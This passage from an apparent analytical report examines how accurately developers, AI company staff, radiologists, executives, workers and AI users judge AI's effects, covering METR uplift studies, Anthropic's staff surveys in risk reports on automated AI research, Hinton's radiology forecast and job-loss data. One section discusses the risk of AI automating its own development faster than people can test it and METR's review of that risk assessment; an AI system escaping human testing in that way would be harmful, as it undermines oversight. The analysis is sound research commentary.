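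TFD then assumed that half of the developers and jobs were missing from the data and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest recorded gains, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high figures, but its method cannot produce estimates far above the recorded gains, and a job that AI shortens from 20 hours to two would be far outside that range.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants all had eight hours to do the same task, which was to make a program for adapting an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

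That is a large difference between two models that are both far better than those of early 2025. But it comes from a pilot on a single task with a measurable goal, and the pilot compared one AI with another, so it cannot measure the total gain over working without AI. That total may become impossible to measure on ordinary work as fewer people are willing to give up AI.

### What 349 technical workers reported

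Asking people how much they gain from AI takes far less effort than timing their work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, about their gains. METR asked about speed and value separately, because the two can differ widely when AI changes what people choose to do.

Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 plus 120), so the person seems to be 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth little to their employer.

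The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value. It was also surprised that respondents answered two questions about value differently when the answers should have matched.

The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The trial's developers had held a similar belief, that AI cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were slower. The survey covered other people doing other kinds of work, some of whom may well have gained in 2025, but the similarity is a reason to be careful with the survey's figure of 2 times for March 2026 and its forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

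METR examined the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value they produced. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire.

People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may use it more because it helps them more, or they may have come to believe in it because they use it so much. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody timed the work, and the second trial cannot either because it lost many of the heaviest users.

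METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Many of them test models for a living, so they work closely with AI, but they also knew about the developers' mistake in 2025. METR suggests that this knowledge may have moved their estimates closer to the truth or made them too cautious. Their work may also differ from other people's, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks on which AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to its staff.

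If that explanation is right, people learned something from a published result that they had not learned from using AI. The developers in the first trial worked with AI for weeks and changed their estimate by only four points. But METR's staff had a base rate, because they knew how often people like them had been wrong. Checking whether they were right to lower their answers would require measuring their work. METR has started to do this, using 5,305 records of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to estimate an upper limit on their gains.

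### Staff surveys in AI companies' risk reports

Judgements about danger also rely on this kind of estimate. If AI did most of the work of improving AI, new models could arrive faster than people could test them or agree on rules for them. Anthropic therefore checks whether each new model could substitute for its research staff or dramatically speed up its progress. In the July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

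*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that surveys of staff and managers are among the best tools available for measuring how much AI speeds up research inside a company, especially for models that the public cannot use. Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly.

| When | Who answered | Average or median gain reported |
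|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% more productive |
| Late 2025, for Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 people in a Slack poll | About 4 times |
| October 2026, for the best internal model | Staff voting on Slack with emoji | About 12 times as fast |

The rise is not a clean trend, because the questions and the people differed each time. Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell what the 4 times figure meant. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in *wunan's shortform*, suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

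Anthropic relied on such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The company's standard tests could no longer rule out the danger because the model scored near the maximum on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic instead based its case mainly on the survey, which covered 16 staff.

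METR (2026), which reviewed the report, thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own findings on how badly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more because each person was 6% of the sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

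METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. Researchers using much better tools might overestimate less, or even underestimate. This weakens one possible defense of the survey, which is that if even staff's inflated estimates fall short of the danger level, the true figure must too. Anyone who routinely subtracts 40 points from staff estimates because of the 2025 gap will be slow to notice when the gains become real. METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, although AI that only helps researchers could speed up progress a great deal before then.

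By autumn 2026, METR had produced an outside estimate to compare with the staff's own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

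Staff who voted in the Slack polls that October estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both figures could still be right. Suppose half of a research project's time is spent on hands-on work and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the hands-on work 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 54% as long, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, the developers' estimates and METR's measurement both concerned how long jobs took, and they contradicted each other.

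For judging risk, the company's overall pace of research matters more than how fast individual developers feel they work, and Anthropic had trouble estimating that too. In its August risk report, it told the public that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

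Few outsiders can check these estimates. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

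METR advises AI companies to survey more people, ask about value instead of speed, and favor managers or productivity specialists over the people doing the work. Managers can compare many workers, and their estimates depend less on remembering their own effort accurately. But they are also one step removed from the tool, and according to MacKenzie's certainty trough, people at that distance would be the most confident. Nobody has yet tested whether managers' estimates are better.

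Staff accounts are still part of the evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release using its own tests, a questionnaire completed by Anthropic, and an interview with one of the company's researchers. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

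## Radiologists, executives and employees on AI and jobs

One famous prediction about AI replacing workers is now old enough to check. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Hinton expected AI to interpret these images better than radiologists within a few years.

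Hinton was close to AI itself, but closeness means something different for the other people in this section. Radiologists know an occupation that AI is entering, executives decide how many people their firms employ, and employees do the work that AI might take over.

### Hinton's forecast and the radiologists' reply

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, had set off the AI boom by becoming very good at recognising what is in a picture, and radiologists' work is interpreting medical images. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. In a fuller quotation in the Australian magazine Inside Story, he also said it might take ten years.

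The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and found the argument compelling. He recalls that neither of the two other prominent AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, pushed back. Looking back, he distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his recommendation to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an authority on the prediction, but the recommendation also depended on what else radiologists do, which was outside his field. Gans and his co-authors examined the job for their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep for some time, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked. They left open whether radiologists would fill these roles.

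Radiologists remember being sceptical. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), a New York Times article, quotes Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. He said his department had not expected AI to replace them: "We knew how hard it is and all that is involved." This recollection was published nine years later, so hindsight may have shaped it. The department's actions in 2016 are better evidence. Its leaders set up a group to assess the threat and decided to invest in AI to improve their own work.

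Medical students, who had yet to choose a specialty, seem to have taken Hinton more seriously. In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Wachter reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology training posts in 2020, and he blames fear of AI for the low figure. By 2024, the number of these graduates choosing radiology had nearly doubled.

### What happened to radiologists

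Both of Hinton's deadlines, five years and ten years, have passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade, according to an economist interviewed for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% to more than 400, but that often-quoted example is clearly not typical.

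Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a slightly earlier average of $520,000, which was already 48% above the 2015 level. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same years, so most of that increase was inflation. There is clearer evidence of a staff shortage. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and a fifth of them had been advertised for more than 60 days. Since training often takes five or six years, hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would have stopped getting new radiologists in about 2022.

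They would also have lost them just as AI was spreading through the specialty. About three-quarters of the more than 1,000 AI applications that American regulators have approved for medicine are for radiology. At the Mayo Clinic, AI sharpens images, looks for blood clots that nobody had asked about, and measures kidneys, which saves one specialist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. She still does the interpretation herself. Nationally, only about half of radiologists use AI at all, and most of the tools look for a single problem in a single type of image. One radiologist told Wachter about a demonstration in which a fracture detector found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone the company had not trained it on.

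The evidence from breast screening is mixed. In the 1990s, computer aids for reading mammograms did well in trials. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from American community clinics and found that clinics using the aids performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. AI did much better in a recent Swedish trial, which randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to the standard reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which AI read the scans first, then sent suspicious ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI procedure detected 20% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

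### Close to image recognition, far from the job

John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist, explained to Wachter why he still has a job. He said the people who made the predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Their programs could tell a dog from a sailboat, and they assumed radiology was the same task with medical images. But the same X-ray can mean different things in different patients. When AIDS first appeared, Wachter's radiologist would read a faint smudge on the lungs as normal in one man and as a deadly infection in another, depending on the patient's age and sexual orientation.

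On narrow tests of image recognition, Hinton's five-year forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In 2017, only a year after he made it, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The simpler explanation that Hinton, like many people who build AI, was too optimistic about his own technology therefore fits the facts less well. His error was to assume that a model that did well on such tests could do a radiologist's job. That error was partly within his field, because the accuracy of these models can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital other than the one that supplied their training data.

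A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI took over all of the interpretation and nothing else, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1 divided by 0.64). Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if doctors ordered 56% more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% as American hospitals replaced film with faster digital systems.

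The calculation gives a very different result for other radiologists. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work from home, reading scans all day and speaking to almost nobody. If interpretation takes up 90% of their time, fully automating it would let one radiologist do the work of ten, and scanning is unlikely to grow enough to make up for that.

Legal and insurance rules protect radiologists' jobs more than the variety of their work does. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. These rules would slow the replacement of radiologists even if the software were perfect, and someone who knew only the software's accuracy would have had no reason to think of them.

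Radiologists also had an interest in their answer. People in any threatened occupation can be expected to say that a machine could never do their job, and they will seem right until one does. Callstrom's reply therefore counts for less than a correct prediction from someone with nothing at stake, such as Gans and his co-authors, who reached a similar but more guarded view. Employers can have the opposite interest. Mitchell Katz is a doctor, but he also heads New York's public hospitals, which pay their radiologists. He has claimed that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which disputes the claim.

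In a 2025 email to Lohr, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists working with AI to do most image interpretation. This clarification makes his prediction easier to defend than his recommendation to stop training radiologists, since hospitals would also lose the other work radiologists do.

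He may still prove right about the direction. Wachter suspects that hospitals will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans, but that this will take several decades. Most of the evidence from the past ten years concerns software that looks for one disease at a time. It is weak evidence of what will happen if hospitals get a general system that can read any scan and compare it with the patient's records, and a radiologist who was right about the old tools has no track record on that question.

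### Executives and employees answer the same questions

Nobody seems to have collected numerical forecasts from a large group of radiologists in 2016. Economists have now asked both managers and workers in the wider economy the same questions about AI and jobs. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said that AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

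About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions in December 2025, and on average they thought AI would raise employment at their firm by 0.5%. The fair comparison is with American executives, who expected a cut of 1.2%. The 0.7% cut used for comparison in the paper's summary covers all four countries. Executives also expected a larger productivity gain than employees did, 2.25% against 0.92%, according to AI News.

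These averages are approximate because respondents chose among five answers, from a large increase to a large decrease, and the economists counted every large decrease (more than 5%) as 7.5%. A firm planning to cut half its staff therefore counts the same as one planning to cut 6%. Across the four countries, 63% of executives expected no effect, 18% a small cut and 8% a large one. If the firms in the last group cut a fifth of their jobs, the average loss would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%.

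Differences in AI use don't explain the disagreement, because employees reported using it about 1.8 hours a week and executives about 1.5. Executives know their firm's plans, and their past forecasts of its sales and employment a year ahead have closely matched the results. But their forecasts are partly statements of intent, and an executive who expects AI to reduce jobs can make that forecast come true by cutting them.

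Employees may also overlook AI's effect on hiring. British executives who expected cuts said that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. An employee who saw vacancies go unfilled but no colleagues dismissed could reasonably conclude that AI had done no harm. A survey of the firm's employees would leave out the people most affected, who never got hired.

In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a 1.4% reduction. They could be learning from their own use of AI, which rose by about half in that time, or repeating what they read in the news.

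*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 American executives, found that expectations also differed by company size. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while small ones expected modest gains. Employees' reports are similar. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees in February 2026, 33% of those at AI-adopting organisations with at least 10,000 staff reported cuts and 30% reported expansion (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). At organisations of the same size that had not adopted AI, 23% reported cuts and 36% reported expansion. AI may not have caused the cuts, since companies that adopt it early may have been shrinking anyway.

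### Frequent users fear more for their own jobs

In Gallup's February poll, 18% of workers thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their own job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The share was 23% among workers at organisations that had adopted AI.

Frequent AI users are also more afraid of losing their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analyzes four rounds of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to expect to lose their job as those who used it a few times a month or year. Workers whose occupations contain more tasks that AI can do were also more afraid.

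Frequent users may be right to be afraid, because unlike people who never use the software, they see which of their tasks it can already do. But their fear also varied with how their employer treated them. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 percentage points weaker among workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Makridis followed the same people over time, so differences in personality can't explain this. Gallup, which sells management advice, concludes that good managers calm people down. Managers who respect their staff may also be less likely to replace them, in which case those workers are right to be calmer.

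Although frequent AI users worry most about AI taking jobs, they have so far been more likely to keep theirs than people who rarely or never use it. This finding comes from a Gallup analysis of laid-off workers, reported by the human-resources news site People Matters. The analysis also found little sign that those laid off blamed AI. Frequent users tend to have office jobs with more senior duties, which may explain much of their advantage. Their fear is about the next five years, so the layoffs of the last two don't refute it.

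If "likely" means a chance of at least 50%, then the 18% are well calibrated as a group only if at least half of them, or 9% of all American employees, lose their job to technology by early 2031. American executives expect a net job loss of 1.2% in three years. Both figures can be right, because a firm can eliminate one person's job and create another, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the worried workers will keep their jobs or that executives are underestimating the losses.

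### What payroll records show

Payroll records show what employers did rather than what they expected to do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, an American payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment at these firms had grown by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. These figures show no mass displacement, which matches what executives say about the past three years. Most forecasters had also expected little change in employment by now.

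Young workers are the exception. Since 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Young workers fared worse mainly because employers hired fewer of them, which is how the British executives said they would make their cuts. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

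Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Large firms are overrepresented in the sample, and executives at large firms most often expect cuts.

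If AI were responsible, the damage should be worst at workplaces that use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this for Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect early, including software development, customer support and journalism. The researchers compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared, so that any steady difference between the two groups would cancel out.

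Two years later, they found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day and reported large gains earned no more than they otherwise would have. Danish employers, like those in the United States, hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, but the decline was no larger at employers that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

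This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall in entry-level hiring, but it has two gaps. An employer that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year would count as a non-adopter if it hasn't adopted AI yet. The records also end in December 2024, before agents that carry out long tasks on their own were widely used. The Danish study doesn't contradict the executives either, because they expect effects of around 1% over three years, which could fall within its 2% margin.

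Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official American household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. There was still no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't yet looking for one, which raises the rate by nearly two percentage points.

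Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest unemployment rate in years, but no such rise appeared that summer. The flat unemployment rate makes it less likely that large numbers of young people can't find any work. It doesn't rule out the decline in the payroll records, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed.

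Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong" (City AM's *‘Delighted to be wrong’*).

### Which forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | True in some tests of single diseases, not for reading scans in general |
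| Hinton, 2016: hospitals can stop training radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 | Not at the early end; open until 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2025: people with up to a year's experience will stay near 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies | 2026, 2030 and 2040 | Open |
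| American executives: AI will cut jobs at their firms by 1.2% | Around the end of 2028 | Open |
| American employees: AI will add 0.5% | Around the end of 2028 | Open |
| 18% of American employees: technology will probably eliminate their own job | Early 2031 | Open |

Amodei said only that it "could" happen, so there is no probability to score, and his range of one to five years gives the forecast a four-year window in which to come true. He has since said that AI may also expand some kinds of work. Hinton gave no number either, but "completely obvious" suggests at least 95%. If Hinton's recommendation is treated as a forecast that the jobs would disappear, a 95% probability gets a Brier score of 0.90.

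LEAP's question about entry-level hiring is the easiest in the table to check, since anyone with the companies' hiring data can count the entry-level hires. Their share of hiring was 15% in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the share to stay near its current low until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to be back to 10% by then. A correct forecast would not show that AI was the cause, and some of the panel gave the state of the economy as the reason instead.

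The dispute between executives and employees will be harder to settle. By the end of 2028, every firm will know how many people it employs, but not how many it would have employed without AI. The software developers who misjudged their own speed had the same difficulty. Ordinary changes in business could also easily hide a difference of 1.7 percentage points over three years.

Comparing firms would get around some of this. If AI is the cause, firms whose executives predicted large cuts should have shed more jobs by 2028 than similar firms whose executives predicted none. The same surveys collect each firm's employment, and the economists plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year. The comparison still would not show whether executives had foreseen the cuts or intended them, since the same executives decide whether to make them.

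## Heavy users and how risky AI seems to them

Closeness here means regular use, at work or at home. In the Gallup polls that Makridis analysed, workers who use AI often are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. But when researchers ask about AI in general, heavy users usually see more good in it and less danger than other people do. Most of the evidence concerns attitudes, such as whether people think AI will be good for society, and nobody can yet tell whether those views are right. A few experiments have tested users on questions with correct answers.

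### Users think better of AI than non-users do

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who used generative AI more had better opinions of it. Most non-users had a negative opinion of both its abilities and its impact. Casual users were overwhelmingly positive about both, and so were "proficient" users, who said they used AI in advanced ways for complex tasks.

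Only 6.5% of the sample, about 62 people, were non-users. Of the participants, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a national survey, probably because the invitation's title mentioned generative AI and attracted people who already liked it. The proficient users also rated their own proficiency, so the label measures confidence as much as skill.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024, a sample closer to the American population. They asked how worried people were about eight possible outcomes, including fake recordings that sway an election, police software that singles out certain communities, and robots that become conscious. On a seven-point scale, people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were only 0.26 points less worried than those who had not, after adjustment for education, trust in science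 and several other differences. Women were more worried than men by almost exactly the same amount. The gap in support for further development of AI was much larger, with users 0.86 points more supportive than non-users.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveys people chosen to represent all adults, and its results are less positive. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Only 16% of those surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Even if everyone in that 16% used chatbots, they would make up only about a third of chatbot users. The overwhelmingly positive users in Li and colleagues' survey are therefore unlikely to be typical, although the two surveys worded their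 questions differently.

Many of Pew's respondents like their own chatbot but still expect AI to do harm. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, or roughly 61% and 10% of users. Young people use AI more than older people do, yet 48% of adults under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. This does not prove that use makes young people pessimistic, since the young pessimists may be the ones who avoid chatbots. Young people also have more to lose if AI caused the fall in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in occupations exposed to it.

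### Experts, superforecasters and the public

People who work with AI professionally are more positive about it than the public in every survey that compares the two groups. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares its own survey of practitioners and the public with one Pew published in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports another Pew comparison, on how people will do their jobs. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how AI will affect the United States over the next 20 years.

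| Share expecting a positive effect | People close to AI | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, long-term impact | 56% of experts | 17% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, long-term impact | 33% of practitioners | 10% |
| Pew, how people do their jobs | 73% of experts | 23% |
| LEAP, the United States over 20 years | 57.5% of experts | 42.0% |

The first two surveys found very different shares of optimists, but in both, people who work with AI were about 3.3 times as likely to be optimistic as the public. This ratio therefore seems more reliable than either survey's percentages. It was much smaller on LEAP's panel, mostly because LEAP's public was far more positive than Pew's. Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, and 31% did, but dividing them in the same proportion as the people who took a side would raise the optimistic share of Pew's public from 16% to only about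 25%. LEAP's members of the public, like its economists, are probably more interested in AI than most people.

LEAP also asked superforecasters, and 69.8% of them expected a positive effect, a larger share than among the experts. Superforecasters are generalists, so industry salaries cannot be the only source of optimism. Yet superforecasters on the same panel thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event likely by 2050. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm overall and still expect a disaster along the way. Surveys that treat a favourable opinion of AI as a sign that someone thinks it safe will misclassify such people.

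Among the LEAP experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public, and 58.3% thought it would make them better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. But 68.4% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as the public's 66.7%. About half of the superforecasters expected this too.

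### Why the link between use and optimism cannot settle who is right

People who already like AI may be quicker to start using it. Use may also reassure them without teaching them anything about the dangers, as when a tool comes to feel safe after a hundred uneventful sessions. Or they may learn that AI is safer or more useful than they had thought. Their optimism is evidence about AI only in this last case.

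Selection alone could produce a large gap in worry between users and non-users. Suppose half of a town's 1,000 adults are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried and 80% of the unworried start using it. Of the 500 users, 100 are worried, and of the 500 non-users, 400 are. A survey would find non-users four times as likely to be worried, although nobody had changed their mind. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which looks for a link between use and attitudes in Pew's data, acknowledges that a survey taken at one moment cannot separate selection from a real effect of use.

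Some evidence suggests that worry keeps people away from AI. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment, and it exceeded 45 percentage points among young, digitally fluent people with strong concerns about society. Women's views of AI's risk to society were among the best predictors of whether they used it, while men's views predicted their use less well. Stephany and Duszynski think that women who stay away may be responding reasonably to real harms. But the survey sampled different people each year, so it cannot rule out that using AI had made people less worried.

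The Next Web reports that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots say they aren't interested in them, so fear is probably not the main reason for most non-users. However, some people who disapprove of AI may also say they aren't interested.

Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI removes part of the difficulty, but other things can change between surveys. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), staff at a state transport department answered 16 questions about Microsoft's Copilot before and after using it for eight weeks. The questions covered its usefulness, its ease of use, their trust in it and their intention to use it. The staff also took training during those weeks, so a rise in trust could come from the training, the tool or both.

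### What happens when researchers decide who uses AI

Random assignment avoids selection effects. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They asked everyone to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The typical participant took 28 minutes to finish the tasks and the questions about AI that followed.

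People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or do more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that it poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were neither more nor less afraid for their own jobs.

Polishing an email with a chatbot gives a person almost no information about whether AI threatens humanity, so the change in people's answers about that threat looks more like reassurance than learning. A pleasant experience with one tool seems to have influenced their opinions on a distant question. A more generous reading is that some people had pictured an all-powerful machine, saw what the ChatGPT of 2023 was actually like, and calmed down for good reason. But most of those who used it rated it as useful, so few can have been reassured by finding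 it feeble. Haslberger and colleagues asked for opinions straight after the tasks, so they could not tell how long the change would last.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with one and the others did not. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot itself and gave them a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do. It also made them less afraid of AI in medicine, but barely changed their fears about more abstract or speculative uses or their hopes for society.

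These results seem to contradict the finding about humanity, but the smaller experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. If Schmidt and colleagues split their participants evenly and asked a yes-or-no question, a difference of less than about 13 points between the groups could plausibly be chance. With Haslberger and colleagues' groups of more than 500, that threshold falls to about 6 points. More interestingly, fear and awe fell together. A first conversation seems to teach people something true about a chatbot's limits while also making them more comfortable with it, so people who become calmer about AI aren't necessarily deluded.

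The experiment also appears to conflict with Gallup's finding that frequent users fear more for their jobs, but the dates may explain this. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the researchers cautioned that they had tested people in mid-2023, before ChatGPT was part of most workplaces, and that fear for one's job might rise as AI became more powerful. The experiment also gave people only half an hour with a chatbot, while frequent users may have spent months watching it do their own work.

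Americans have grown more worried about AI as its use has spread. In Pew's polls, the share who are more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). This is compatible with AI use reassuring people, because the effect that Haslberger and colleagues measured is too small to show up in a national trend. The share of adults using chatbots grew by 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. If each new user became 8.5 percentage points less likely to see a threat, national opinion would shift by about 1.4 points, which news about AI could easily outweigh.

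### Spotting AI text and judging one's own answers

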